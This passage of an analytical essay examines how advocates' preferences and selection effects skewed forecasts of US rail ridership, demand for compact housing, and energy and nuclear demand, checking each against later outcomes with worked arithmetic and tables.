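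These modellers may have been right that they had little influence, though people have an obvious reason to describe themselves to an interviewer as powerless rather than dishonest. Pickrell found that officials often raised their cost projections and lowered their ridership projections after choosing rail, but did not reconsider the choice in any of the eight cities. If officials had already made up their minds, a modeller could easily conclude that an accurate forecast would change nothing.

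The interviews point to a mixture of lying, client pressure, sincere hope and indifference. Nobody has measured the proportions, and they can't be worked out from passenger counts alone.

### Trains that did not run

Defenders of the forecasts reply that many were never fairly tested. *Supply Side Analysis & Verification of Ridership Forecasts* (Chavan, 2005) reports the argument that if an agency does not provide the service a forecast assumed, a shortfall in passengers is not evidence that the forecast was wrong. In the terms used for population figures, such a forecast was a projection whose conditions were not met.

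The facts partly support this. In addition to the less frequent trains, Miami ran only about 40 per cent of the connecting buses it had planned, and in Sacramento 91 buses an hour reached the suburban stations at peak times instead of 399. People who cannot get to a station will not use the line, even if the planner understood their preferences well.

But service cuts explain only part of the gap, because Pickrell's calculation already allows for them. Most of the trains still ran often enough for people to turn up without a timetable, and he thought the difference could have made rail dramatically less convenient only in Portland and Sacramento. Low ridership may also have caused the cuts. Passenger forecasts for Bangkok's Skytrain, for example, were 2.5 times too high, so after it opened its operator ran shorter trains and left the surplus ones in the depot.

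Another problem with the defence is that officials used these figures to decide what to build, so they needed to know how many passengers would come given the service the city was likely to run. If a city has never paid for a bus every few minutes, assuming that it will start is itself an optimistic forecast.

New lines also need time to attract passengers, but the ten lines in Pickrell's original report were still below their forecasts when the US Federal Transit Administration, which funds these projects, reviewed them in 2007. The agency's *Predicted Versus Actual Impacts of Capital Investment Grants Projects* (2021) reports that the average line had reached only 42 per cent of its forecast, and the best had reached 76 per cent.

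### How selection inflates honest forecasts

A more serious objection is the selection effect that Eliasson and Fosgerau described, which arises even when some proposals are better than others. Suppose a government receives proposals for nine lines. Three would actually attract 20,000 passengers a day, three 30,000 and three 40,000. In each group, one forecast is 10,000 too low, one is exactly right and one is 10,000 too high.

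| Passengers the line would attract | Low forecast | Accurate forecast | High forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 30,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| 40,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |

The average error across all nine proposals is zero. The government builds every line with a forecast of at least 40,000 passengers, which means three lines with a combined forecast of 130,000. They carry only 110,000, so their combined forecast was 18 per cent too high. Anyone who checks those three lines will find two overestimates and no underestimates. The forecasts that were too low were all for lines that were never built, so nobody can discover those errors by counting passengers.

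The government was still right to use the forecasts. The lines it chose average about 36,700 passengers, compared with 30,000 for all nine proposals. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that choosing projects by their forecasts gives better results than the average proposal, as long as better projects tend to get better forecasts. They use this result to reject Flyvbjerg's argument that errors of this size make cost-benefit analysis useless.

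To see how large the effect could be, they ran simulations with 461 road and rail proposals that had competed for places in Sweden's transport plan for 2010 to 2021. They treated the official benefits and costs as true, added random errors and selected the 100 proposals with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 per cent, the selected projects' benefits were overestimated by about 15 per cent. When it was 50 per cent, the overestimate was about 30 per cent.

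Those figures are well below the 106 per cent for rail, or even the 65 per cent with the German projects included. Much noisier forecasts or fiercer competition would increase the effect, but the simulations do not suggest that selection alone produced the rail results. Governments also select roads, and forecasts for the chosen roads show no comparable overestimate, possibly because forecasts matter less when governments choose roads. But strong competition for money would increase both the selection effect and the temptation to exaggerate, so we cannot separate the two by comparing rail with road.

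Whatever its size, the selection effect leaves the testimony of Wachs's consultants untouched.

### Why American forecasts improved

Until 2001 the Federal Transit Administration judged proposals for new lines mainly by forecast ridership. Its new measure also counted the time existing passengers would save, and expressed the total benefit in dollars. This was difficult to calculate, so in 2003 the agency issued a program called Summit to help.

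As a side effect, Summit produced detailed reports on each ridership forecast that let planners and federal reviewers see what a model was doing at each stage. Many models turned out to contain serious mistakes. A consultant told Transfers Magazine that Summit had exposed practice so bad that it was "almost criminal or fraudulent", and that forecasters had learned more from it in 13 years than they had in the previous 13. Hardly anyone liked the measure itself. One transit manager never understood it, even after economists explained it in person. Congress abolished it in 2012, but by then forecasters had corrected many of their models.

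In *Crystal Balls and Black Boxes*, Voulgaris (2017) combined interviews with 13 transit professionals and a statistical analysis of 67 completed projects, and found that ridership forecasts had improved steadily. Shorter construction periods explained some of the improvement. So did a shift in what people thought forecasts were for, from mainly promoting a project, to making the competition for federal money fair, and eventually to helping local officials decide what to build. This agrees with what the 29 modellers said, since forecasters who expect somebody to use their figures have more reason to get them right.

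The federal agency's own reviews show a large improvement. The average project attracted 42 per cent of its forecast passengers in the first review, 67 per cent in the second, 72 per cent in the third and 92 per cent in the latest, which covers lines that opened between 2007 and 2015. In the latest review, the total number of passengers across all projects was 83 per cent of the total forecast, because large projects did worse against their forecasts than small ones.

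Some of this improvement comes from an easier test. The earlier reviews had to use forecasts for about 20 years ahead, whereas the latest one uses forecasts for the opening year, made when the agency signed the grant. By then planners had often corrected their first figures. For Cleveland's Euclid Avenue busway, they first forecast 21,100 passengers a day, then 13,500 by the time of the grant. It attracted 14,300, more than the later forecast but only 68 per cent of the earlier one. The review also lists long-range forecasts for 24 of the projects, and ridership had reached on average only about 56 per cent of them. That comparison is too harsh because the target years were still far off, but it shows how much the choice of forecast affects the measured accuracy.

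Using a nearer date is still a real reform. Pickrell recommended it in 1992, partly because it removes assumptions that planners commonly manipulated, such as that traffic would keep getting slower and driving more expensive. Since 2013 the agency has gone further and required a forecast of how many people would use the line if it were open today, so planners can no longer improve the result by assuming a booming city centre in twenty years' time.

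Forecasts became more accurate after the reforms, but this does not show what had been wrong before, because the improvement fits all three explanations. Better review would catch both deliberate exaggeration and honest mistakes, and it would weaken the selection effect by making forecasts less noisy.

Newer and broader data suggest that some optimism remains. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are public transit investments based on accurate forecasts?*, analysed 164 large American transit projects, the biggest collection so far. Ridership was about 52 per cent below forecasts made before 2000 and about 22 per cent below later ones. Around 70 per cent of all the projects attracted fewer passengers than predicted. *Capital Investment Grants Program* (2023), by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports that ridership on rail extensions in Charlotte and Seattle was about 30 per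 cent below forecast in each city, and that the agencies responsible blamed overly optimistic assumptions in their travel models.

Forecasters' optimism does not explain all of the recent shortfall. American transit lost passengers from 2012 even though the economy and population were growing, and planners had good reason to expect that growth to bring more passengers. Hoque attributes much of the decline to ride-hailing services, cheaper petrol and higher fares, and found that the forecasts look more accurate after adjusting for these changes. The pandemic then sharply reduced train travel everywhere, so it is hard to tell whether forecasts for the newest lines were too optimistic or just unlucky.

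## Assuming that the preferred policy will succeed: forecasts of denser cities

A forecast of what a country will build depends partly on laws and subsidies that nobody has passed yet. Someone who campaigns for those laws can easily forecast as though the campaign will succeed.

Many American planners have long supported compact development, or smart growth. This means building flats, townhouses and houses on small plots, close enough to shops and workplaces that people need to drive less. In the 2000s its supporters published two prominent forecasts of how far the country would adopt it. Americans have since built enough homes to check part of each forecast.

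### A surplus of large-lot houses

In *Leadership in a New Era* (2006), the planning professor Arthur C. Nelson projected what kinds of homes Americans would need in 2025. In the same paper, he argued that zoning rules still assumed a country full of families with children, and he urged planners to change those rules and push for financial incentives for redevelopment.

Nelson began with other researchers' household projections, which implied 140 million households in 2025, up from 108 million in 2000. Only 4 million of the extra 32 million would have children, while 11 million would be people living alone. He then multiplied the total by the share of people who preferred each type of home in housing surveys, most of which the development industry had run for its own use. By his reading, 38 per cent wanted a flat or townhouse, 37 per cent a detached house on a lot smaller than a sixth of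 an acre (about 670 square metres), and 25 per cent a detached house on a larger lot. The demand for large-lot houses in 2025 would therefore be

0.25 × 140 million = 35 million.

The country already had 57 million of them in 2003, which left a surplus of 22 million. This figure was one of three results Nelson printed side by side, though people often quote it as his forecast.

| Assumed mix of homes in 2025 | Share on large lots | Large-lot houses needed | Change from 2003 |
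|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in 2003 | 54.2% | 76 million | 19 million more |
| Halfway between the two | 39.6% | 56 million | 1 million fewer |
| Same as in the surveys | 25% | 35 million | 22 million fewer |

All three results use the same number of households, so the difference between a shortage of 19 million and a surplus of 22 million comes entirely from what Nelson assumed people would want. The table is a set of projections, but Nelson also made a hedged forecast. Nelson thought the 2003 mix was unlikely to last, and concluded that until 2025 people might want new homes to be "almost exclusively" flats, townhouses and houses on small lots.

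He expected the outer suburbs to take about two-thirds of the growth in large metropolitan areas, with smaller lots than before. He did not forecast the mass return to city centres that some readers thought he had predicted.

### What the surveys could support

The most recent national survey Nelson cited, from 2004, found that 57 per cent of people preferred a detached house on a one-acre lot. If he had used that share, he would have projected a need for 80 million large-lot houses and a shortage of 23 million. He had a reason not to use it, because such surveys usually don't ask what people would give up to get the acre. He was also cautious in places. He used the lowest estimate of the share who preferred small lots, from a range of 37 to 57 per cent, and put an even denser case in a footnote.

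However, he applied the 37 per cent to all households, while the Atlanta survey he cited to support it covered only people in neighbourhoods of detached houses. About 40 per cent of them would accept a smaller lot in return for pavements, nearby shops and similar amenities. By his own figures, only 62 per cent of all households wanted a detached house. If 40 per cent of those would take a small lot, the other 60 per cent would want a large one. That is 37 per cent of all households, or 52 million, which reduces the surplus from 22 million to 5 million.

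In a comment on the paper, printed in the same journal, Emil Malizia, a planning professor at the University of North Carolina, thought that Nelson had interpreted the surveys correctly but that the surveys themselves might be unreliable. Respondents had selected themselves, so they might not represent the population, and surveys that showed pictures got quite different results from telephone surveys. Malizia also noted that people don't always do what they say they want, and that Americans would have no obesity epidemic if they acted on their desire to eat healthily. He added that if wages stagnated, most new households might have to take whatever housing they could afford, regardless of where they wanted to live.

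Nelson had already acknowledged that people may not behave as they say, but wrote that he would distrust the surveys more if planners had run them. He also quoted Jonathan Levine, a co-author of the Atlanta survey, who argued that zoning and lending policies stopped developers from building enough compact neighbourhoods. If so, past sales understate how many people want to live in them.

Levine's argument is a good reason not to rely on sales alone, but it makes the forecast depend on zoning changes. If zoning is limiting the supply of compact homes, builders can meet demand only once somebody changes the zoning, which Nelson was urging planners to do. Malizia trusted the market more and opposed the financial incentives. He thought developers would build compact homes without help if people wanted them and could afford them.

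### What had happened by the mid-2020s

Nelson's household projections were fairly accurate. He expected 39 million people to be living alone in 2025, and the Census Bureau estimated about 38.5 million in 2024. He projected 140 million households in total, and the actual number was about 132 million.

His assumption about preferences was much less accurate. If there had been 22 million more large-lot houses than people wanted, owners would have had to leave many empty or sell them cheaply. In 2024 only about 15 million American homes of all kinds were empty, including holiday homes and flats between tenants. Among homes meant for owner-occupiers, about 1 per cent were vacant and for sale, compared with almost 3 per cent in 2008.

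A surplus need not leave houses empty, because prices can fall until somebody buys them. Nelson expected this, and thought poorer families might end up sharing large suburban houses. But house prices rose well ahead of inflation between 2006 and 2024. Nelson had treated the high price of flats as an early sign of changing demand, because the typical flat had just become more expensive than the typical house nationally. That soon reversed, and by 2024 the typical house resold for roughly $50,000 more than the typical flat.

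One of his warnings was that owners on the suburban fringe might end up owing more than their houses were worth, and that some would default. Within two years this was happening across the country. Reckless lending explains the housing crash better than a change in taste does, particularly since prices later recovered.

New lots have also become smaller, as Nelson expected. About two-thirds of the new detached houses sold in 2023 stood on less than a fifth of an acre, compared with about half in 1999. But the remaining third were on large lots by his definition, so demand was far from "almost exclusively" for other types of home.

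Cost probably explains the smaller lots better than taste does. If Americans had lost interest in houses with gardens, houses should have become cheaper relative to flats, but their relative price rose. Expensive land gives builders a reason to fit more houses on it, and buyers who can't afford a larger lot will take a smaller one, which is close to what Malizia described. A change in taste may still have contributed. A retired couple, for example, may want both a smaller garden and lower costs, and national averages cannot separate the two motives.

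### Unsellable homes by 2040

Nelson later made a similar forecast with a new date, predicting that older Americans would struggle to sell as many as 15 million homes by 2040 (Mittan, 2020, *Study Predicts Millions of Unsellable Homes Could Upend Market*). He compared the ages of homeowners in 2018 with those expected in 2038 and found that there might be fewer owners under 65 in 2038, even though most people over 65 would own a home. Younger people might not want the older generation's houses or be able to afford them. He expected the problem to be obvious by 2025, "give or take a few years", mainly in distant suburbs and declining towns rather than in growing cities such as Phoenix.

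With this forecast, Nelson also proposed that the federal government buy unsellable homes and that states encourage older owners to share their houses with younger people.

By 2025 there was no national glut, but the forecast runs to 2040 and concerns particular places, where a national average can hide a glut. In the University of Arizona's *Urban Planning Professor Arthur C. Nelson on Why Cities Need to Make* (2021), Nelson accepts that millennials moved to the suburbs during the pandemic, helped by savings and low interest rates, but he keeps his prediction about older sellers. Between 2006 and 2020 he had shifted his explanation from what people want towards how old they are and what they can afford, yet he still concluded that many suburban houses would lack buyers. That could be resistance to evidence, the fourth mark of contamination, or a sound long-term view that a few unusual years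 did not refute.

### How much would denser building reduce driving?

The second forecast appeared in *Growing Cooler*, a 2008 book by Reid Ewing and four co-authors, published by the Urban Land Institute, a development industry association. Like other normative scenarios, the book starts from a target, in this case cutting US carbon dioxide emissions to 60 to 80 per cent below 1990 levels by 2050. It argues that better cars and fuels cannot deliver transport's share of that cut unless Americans also drive less. It then assumes that between 60 and 90 per cent of new development will be compact and that people living there will drive 30 per cent less. It concludes that compact development could cut carbon dioxide emissions from transport by 7 to 10 per cent in 2050.

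Congress had meanwhile requested a study from the National Research Council, whose committee of twelve experts wrote the Transportation Research Board's *Driving and the Built Environment* (2009). The committee compared a future of continued sprawl with two others. In the low case, builders put 25 per cent of new homes in developments twice as dense as recent ones, and residents of those developments drive 12 per cent less. Total household driving in 2050 would then be 1.3 to 1.7 per cent lower than with continued sprawl. In the high case, 75 per cent of new homes are in the denser developments, and their residents drive 25 per cent less. Total household driving would then be 8.4 to 11 per cent lower.

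A short formula comes close to these results:

cut in driving = share of homes that are new × share of those built compact × cut per compact home

The committee expected 41 to 55 per cent of the homes standing in 2050 to have been built after 2000. With the middle value of 48 per cent, the low case gives 0.48 × 0.25 × 0.12 = 1.4 per cent, and the high case gives 0.48 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 9 per cent. The committee's full calculation gives slightly higher results because it assumes that people in new sprawling suburbs drive more than today's average household, so each compact home saves more miles.

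Changing one term at a time shows where the difference comes from.

| Case | Homes that are new | Built compact | Cut per compact home | Total cut in driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee's low case | 48% | 25% | 12% | 1.4% |
| Low case with more new homes | 55% | 25% | 12% | 1.7% |
| Low case with more built compact | 48% | 75% | 12% | 4.3% |
| Low case with a larger cut per home | 48% | 25% | 25% | 3.0% |
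| Committee's high case | 48% | 75% | 25% | 9.0% |
| Middle of *Growing Cooler*'s range | 67% | 75% | 30% | 15% |

Moving from the low case to the high case triples the compact share and roughly doubles the cut per home. Because these terms multiply, logarithms are a fair way to divide up the gap between the cases. About 60 per cent of it comes from the compact share and 40 per cent from the cut per home. The compact share is therefore the deciding assumption, the input that changes the conclusion most when varied within a defensible range. Anyone can look for the deciding assumption in a scenario with published inputs, including one about AI.

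Which assumption matters most depends on the range of values considered defensible. The committee also considered a cut of only 5 per cent per compact home, the lowest estimate in the research it reviewed. Going from 5 to 25 per cent multiplies the result by five, so over that range the cut per home matters most instead.

The 12 and 25 per cent figures measure different things. The 12 per cent comes from a Californian study of what happens when density doubles. The 25 per cent comes from a thought experiment in another study, which moved households from Atlanta to somewhere with Boston's density, concentrated jobs and extensive public transport. To get the larger cut in driving, governments would have to do much more than let builders use smaller lots. The high case therefore assumes that policy succeeds both in increasing the number of compact homes and in reducing how much their residents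 drive.

### The argument over the high case

In Ewing, Nelson and Bartholomew (2009), in *Growing Cooler authors respond to National Academies report*, the three planners defend the higher figures. They point out that the book's 7 to 10 per cent covers emissions from all transport, including aircraft and ships, and that the fair comparison is with their estimate of a 12 to 18 per cent cut in metropolitan driving. The same formula reproduces that range. *Growing Cooler* expected two-thirds of the buildings standing in 2050 to be new, and

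0.67 × 0.60 × 0.30 = 12 per cent, while 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.30 = 18 per cent.

The committee's compact share of 75 per cent is the middle of the book's 60 to 90 per cent, so it explains none of the gap between the committee's high case and the middle of the book's range. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much Americans will build, and the rest from different assumptions about the cut per home. Nelson assumed that owners replace 0.6 per cent of homes a year, which implies that a typical home lasts about 170 years. The committee assumed 0.2 per cent, which implies 500 years. The book also included shops and offices, which owners replace sooner than houses, while the committee left them out because it could not predict where they would go.

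The compact share matters much more in the argument over the low case. The book's middle estimate is about ten times the low case. On a logarithmic scale, the compact share accounts for nearly half of that difference, the cut per home for about two-fifths, and the amount of new building for the rest.

The amount of new building is the easiest of the three terms to check so far. Nelson's 2006 paper forecast 51.5 million new homes between 2000 and 2025. By Census Bureau counts, builders completed about 32 million between 2000 and 2024, not counting mobile homes. At that rate, they will have completed about 64 million by 2050, near the bottom of the committee's range of 62 to 105 million. Reaching the 89 million that *Growing Cooler* forecast between 2005 and 2050 would require much faster building. Overestimating construction favours the authors' preferred policy, because the more is built,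 the more planners can redirect. But construction collapsed in the financial crisis, and failure to foresee that explains the error at least as well as wishful thinking does.

The committee failed to agree on only one question, whether 75 per cent of new homes could be compact. In the 1990s nearly half of new American homes were built in areas with less than one home per acre. According to the Transportation Research Board report, builders could roughly meet the 25 per cent case by building half as many homes in such areas. For the 75 per cent case, they would have to build almost nothing there, or fit far more homes into existing neighbourhoods. Some members thought this possible because they expected higher energy prices, carbon taxes and growing public support for denser building. Others called it unrealistic unless states or regions took a strong role in managing growth. The report does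 not record who took which side, so nobody can check whether members split according to their preferences.

The committee's own preference is clearer, because in its Transportation Research Board summary it recommends policies that encourage compact development, while acknowledging that it has less evidence for this than it would like. It still published estimates from under 1 per cent to 11 per cent and told readers that its members disagreed about the top of the range, so people can evidently favour a policy without predicting that it will succeed.

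Ewing and colleagues objected that the committee had a conservative bias, common in academic work, and had assumed that 2050 would look much like the present. They pointed out how much the country had changed between 1970 and 2009. This is a fair warning that expecting a trend to continue is also an assumption. But a future can differ greatly from the present without moving in the direction a forecaster wants, and they listed only causes that favour compact living. They wrote that changing households, rising fuel prices, climate policy and smart growth programmes would "all pull in the same direction".

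Two of those four causes are policies that the authors supported. They also thought it significant that a developers' association, a smart growth group and a clean air group had produced *Growing Cooler*, because all three understood that "dramatic change is necessary and already in motion". Of everything in the two cases, this argument comes closest to treating the desirability of a policy as evidence that it will succeed. The need for a change does not make it likely, and organisations that campaign for a change are unreliable judges of whether it has begun. By 2025 Congress had still not passed the carbon tax that some of the committee's optimists were counting on.

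The reply also treats a projection as an established fact. It cites Nelson's 2006 paper as having "previously shown" that existing large-lot houses could meet all the demand in 2025, but that paper gave three answers, one of which was a shortage of 19 million houses.

The period covered by another of the book's forecasts has now ended, but whether the forecast succeeded depends on how density is averaged. *Growing Cooler* expected developments built between 2007 and 2025 to average 13 homes per acre, up from 7.6 for the existing stock in 2003. If 100 new homes consist of 70 houses at 5 per acre and 30 flats at 30 per acre, they cover 15 acres, an average of 6.7 homes per acre. Averaging the density around each home instead gives 12.5. The committee used both kinds of average and considered both legitimate. A supporter and an opponent of compact building could therefore reach opposite verdicts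 on the same homes by choosing different averages.

### Critics who prefer the suburbs

The best-known critics of these forecasts have preferences too. Randal O'Toole, who has also made forecasts about driverless cars, wrote his criticisms as a senior fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In 1995, city planners proposed rezoning his spread-out neighbourhood for four times as many people, according to The New York Times' *A Son of Portland, Ore., Tries to Puncture the Myth* (2009). Wendell Cox, a transport consultant, wrote *War on the Dream*, a book arguing that policies against sprawl threaten the quality of life.

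O'Toole's best objection, in an article for the Cato Institute, is that Nelson writes about demand without mentioning prices. How many people want a flat depends on what flats and houses cost, so "demand" cannot be a single number. This is correct whatever O'Toole thinks of suburbs. His example is less careful. He asks whether people would rather pay $400,000 for a small flat in a noisy, congested area or $200,000 for a house twice the size in a quiet suburb. Few would choose the flat given the prices and surroundings O'Toole picked. Picking them resembles the second mark of contamination, which is making a convenient choice where the evidence allows several.

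He also claims that planning agencies in San Francisco and Minneapolis–St Paul hired Nelson because they knew what he would conclude, but offers no internal documents to support this. Even if the claim is true, the agencies' choice would be a selection effect, and Nelson could still have been entirely sincere.

In New Geography's *A Housing Preference Sea Change?*, Cox compared Nelson's later estimates for California with the homes people moved into across the state's four largest planning regions. Nelson had estimated that detached houses on conventional lots, defined as more than an eighth of an acre, made up 16 per cent of demand. Cox found that they made up 51 per cent of the increase in occupied homes between 2000 and 2008. Nelson had put flats and other multi-family homes at 62 per cent of demand, but they made up 19 per cent of the increase, and Cox suggested that demand for them was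 "tanking".

Cox's figures are a useful check on the surveys, but they have weaknesses. People can only move into homes that zoning allows, as Levine had argued, and mortgages were exceptionally easy to get from 2000 to 2008. Cox thought the easy credit supported his case, since anyone who wanted a small lot could have borrowed to buy one, but it also helped people who would otherwise have rented flats to buy houses. The census did not record lot sizes for small areas, so he had to estimate them from population density. Demand for flats also did not collapse, and American builders completed about 600,000 of them in 2024, the most in decades.

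Nelson and Cox therefore fit the third mark, since each underestimated the kind of home he liked less. But the comparison is suggestive at best, because they are only two people, both known for arguing about this subject, and one measured what people said while the other measured what they bought. Cox's article contained no dated forecast that he later had to revise, so we cannot use it to judge whether he resists contrary evidence.

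Cox's case for fuel efficiency is stronger. In New Geography's *Obama Fuel Economy Rules Trump Smart Growth*, he argues that stricter standards for cars would reduce emissions far more than denser building. His argument is more credible because the committee reached a similar conclusion despite favouring compact development. It calculated that if fuel economy improved quickly, emissions from cars in 2050 would be 32 to 47 per cent below their 2000 level even with continued sprawl, and 39 to 51 per cent below with 75 per cent compact building. But these figures also depend on policy. In 2020 the Trump administration weakened the Obama-era standards for later models, so a critic who relied on fuel rules was also assuming that a preferred policy would last.

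## Choosing which trend to extend: forecasts of energy demand

People arguing about housing disagreed mostly about inputs, such as how many people want a large lot. Energy forecasters in the 1960s and 1970s could start from the same figures and still reach very different answers because they disagreed about model structure.

### Two rules for the same data

The simpler rule extends past growth. Americans used 67.8 quads of energy in 1970, according to EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2017), the official record kept by the US Energy Information Administration. (A quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, about the energy in 170 million barrels of oil.) If use had kept growing by 3.6 per cent a year, roughly its rate over the previous two decades, then in 2000 it would have been

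67.8 × 1.036³⁰ = 196 quads.

The US Department of the Interior made almost this forecast in 1972, when it predicted 191 quads. Americans actually used 99.

Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, a review of long-range American energy forecasts, contrast this method with end-use analysis, which begins by asking who uses how much energy for what:

energy use = the sum, over all uses, of (number of devices × hours of use × energy per hour)

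Under this rule, growth can end. By the late 1970s nearly every home in California's Sacramento valley had air conditioning, so further rapid growth in electricity for cooling was unlikely. The California Energy Commission used this argument to correctly forecast slower growth in electricity demand.

Each rule makes a different policy look necessary. Extending past growth leaves out the savings from better refrigerators or thicker insulation, so the only remaining question is where to find more supply. The economist William Hogan recalls in *Predictions, Prescriptions, and Policy* that early forecasters barely considered prices. They compared rising demand with falling domestic supply, and the difference looked like a gap for the government to fill. An economist would expect higher prices to close the gap by discouraging use and encouraging production.

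End-use analysis has the opposite weakness, because engineers can imagine improving every device on their list but can't list uses that nobody has invented yet. Craig and colleagues warn that people who use the method can put too much faith in new devices that then fail to work or sell, though others are too pessimistic because they consider only small improvements.

The choice of which trend to extend can double a forecast of energy demand. The United States used about 75 quads in 1976. If the economy doubled by 2000 and energy per dollar of output stayed the same, the country would need 150 quads, the middle of the range in most official projections of the time. If energy per dollar halved, it would need 75. The economy in fact slightly more than doubled, and Joskow (2003), in *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years*, found that energy per dollar fell by 36 per cent between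 the late 1970s and 2000.

Even forecasters who agree to extend a trend must decide how far back it begins. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who had run Oak Ridge National Laboratory and was a leading advocate of nuclear power, recalled in *Energy in Retrospect* (Weinberg, 1990) that many of his colleagues in the early 1970s thought energy use per dollar was constant, as it had been since 1945. They had forgotten that it fell between 1920 and 1940. The longer record suggested that the economy could grow faster than its energy use, which would be impossible if the ratio were constant.

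Forecasters who use a complicated model still have to choose which trend to extend. An international institute in Austria spent several years and millions of dollars on a study of future energy supply. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar there, reproduced the study's results almost exactly with a hand calculator and some of its main assumptions. He concluded that the projections were opinion rather than credible science.

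### Nuclear power in 2000

In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed, promoted and regulated nuclear power, sent President Kennedy a report projecting that the United States would have 734 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, equivalent to more than 700 large reactors. The country now has about 98 gigawatts, according to official figures quoted in SUN DAY Campaign's *Renewables Were 26% of U.S. Electrical Generation and 36% of Installed Capacity* (2026).

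Weinberg notes that the 734 gigawatts represented about 30 per cent of a projected energy total of 135 quads, or roughly 40 quads. Reactors supplied 7.9 quads in 2000, so the nuclear forecast was about five times the actual figure, while the projected total was only 37 per cent too high. On the logarithmic scale used for the housing forecasts, about four-fifths of the nuclear error comes from nuclear power's share of the total and the rest from the total itself. According to Craig and colleagues, the commission's staff used their own judgement to set a growing market share for nuclear power. Most of the error therefore came from an input the staff chose, and it was in the direction the commission wanted.

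Craig and colleagues go further and say the commission designed the forecast to sell nuclear plants. That would make it strategic misrepresentation, but they cite no lower estimate that the commission held privately. They also report that utilities subsidised early reactors because they shared the optimism, so at least some of those who would lose money if the forecast was wrong seem to have believed it.

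The commission did not become more cautious with time. *Energy at the Crossroads* (Smil, 2006), a sceptical talk about energy forecasts of every kind, reports that by 1974 the commission expected 1,200 gigawatts in 2000. This looks like resistance to evidence, but the price of oil had just soared, so an honest forecaster might have expected reactors to benefit.

Other enthusiasts for electricity extended trends past the point where they made sense. Chauncey Starr, who later founded the electricity industry's research institute, noticed in the 1960s that the share of energy used to generate electricity had grown by 2.6 per cent a year. He projected that it would reach about 50 per cent in 2000, but the actual figure was 33 per cent. At his rate the share would double every 27 years, so by 2027 power stations would consume all the country's energy, leaving no petrol for cars. Starr did not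 address this limit in his article.

### A nuclear advocate explains

Weinberg's essay is valuable because it describes the thinking of people who got the forecasts wrong, including himself. After Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States in 1973, he recalled, most experienced energy people assumed almost automatically that nobody could do much about demand. They therefore proposed ways to increase supply, from nuclear fusion to oil shale.

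Weinberg gave two reasons why engineers preferred supply. Designing reactors seemed more glamorous than making cars more efficient. They also thought increasing supply would be easier. To save energy, millions of people would have to turn down the heating or pay more for a better refrigerator, whereas to build a reactor, engineers had to convince only a few. He called conservation a social fix and reactors a technical fix. "But we were wrong again," he wrote. Engineers had overlooked the public's hostility to large power plants and underestimated its willingness to conserve.

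Of the two reasons, only the glamour clearly shows values affecting a forecast. The other was a plausible belief about how people behave that turned out to be false. Weinberg does not say which mattered more, and he was writing with more than fifteen years of hindsight. His account is still some evidence, because he was blaming his own side and had no obvious reason to invent the mistake.

He also thought that the discovery of nuclear fission had changed which questions people asked. Energy policy was hardly an issue in the United States before then, but afterwards people began to worry about future supply because they already had what looked like the solution. A preference for a technology can therefore influence a forecast when people decide what to forecast, before they choose any numbers.

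Weinberg changed his mind despite his enthusiasm. By June 1976 the institute he directed at Oak Ridge expected Americans to use between 101 and 126 quads in 2000, and thought the lower end more likely. It reached this range by accounting for changes in the population and the economy that standard projections left out. Amory Lovins, an opponent of nuclear power, reports this in *Energy Strategy* (1976).

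People agreed that the old forecasts had failed, but their preferences still influenced how they explained the slowdown in energy use. Weinberg described four explanations, each linked to a policy. Economists credited higher prices and wanted the government to leave the market alone. Others credited the shift from manufacturing to services and wanted that shift to go further. Conservationists credited efficient technology and a new ethic, and many of them wanted compulsory standards. Those who credited electrification wanted more electricity. Weinberg thought there was some truth in all four.

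### How far out the forecasts were

The table compares forecasts and projections of American energy use in 2000 with the actual figure of 98.8 quads. Some of the original figures were in exajoules and are converted to quads here.

| Source | Year made | Quads in 2000 | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | 1962 | 135 | +37% |
| Resources for the Future, middle projection | 1963 | 134 | +35% |
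| Department of the Interior | 1972 | 191 | +93% |
| Department of the Interior, revised | 1975 | 163 | +65% |
| Weinberg's institute | 1976 | 101–126 | +2% to +28% |
| Lovins's soft path | 1976 | 95 | −4% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 159 | +61% |
| Ford Foundation study | 1979 | 120 | +21% |
| Resources for the Future, middle projection | 1979 | 114 | +15% |

More data did not always make forecasts more accurate. The Department of the Interior had ten more years of figures in 1972 than the Atomic Energy Commission had in 1962, but its error was more than twice as large. Energy use had grown by more than 4 per cent a year during the 1960s, so extending the recent trend gave a higher forecast than it would have a decade earlier.

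The economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson used a more sophisticated method, which estimates from historical data how energy use responds to prices and incomes. They assumed that in 2000 oil would cost about $25 a barrel and electricity about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, in 2000 prices. Both were close to the actual averages, yet their forecast of energy use was more than 60 per cent too high. According to Craig and colleagues, researchers who later studied forecasts of this type found that the models produced the right consumption only with prices several times higher than the real ones. The researchers blamed the models' structure, which did not allow for rising prices leading people to invent more efficient technology.

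Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast was badly wrong, but the path of oil prices partly excuses the error. Oil was far more expensive in the early 1980s than in 2000, and the efficient cars and buildings that people bought then stayed in use after prices fell. A forecast can therefore have the right price for 2000 and miss the effect of earlier prices. Nothing in the record suggests that Hudson and Jorgenson wanted high energy use, so there is no reason to call their forecast contaminated.

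### Were the oil shocks to blame?

Craig and colleagues blame the forecasting errors mainly on surprise. Forecasters before 1973 did not foresee that year's oil embargo, or how much more efficiently the economy could use energy in response. Planners at Shell had considered the growing power of oil producers in their scenarios, but nobody could have known when a crisis would come.

Forecasts by people with opposite preferences help test this explanation. In the magazine Rain, Lovins later recalled what various groups in 1972 had expected energy demand to be in 2000. People like him thought 125 quads would be ample, and the Sierra Club, an environmental group, suggested 140. The Atomic Energy Commission said 160, other federal agencies about 190 and, he thought, the oil company Exxon about 230. Every figure was too high, even those from people who hoped for low demand. But the figures also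 rise roughly in line with how much each group stood to gain from growth.

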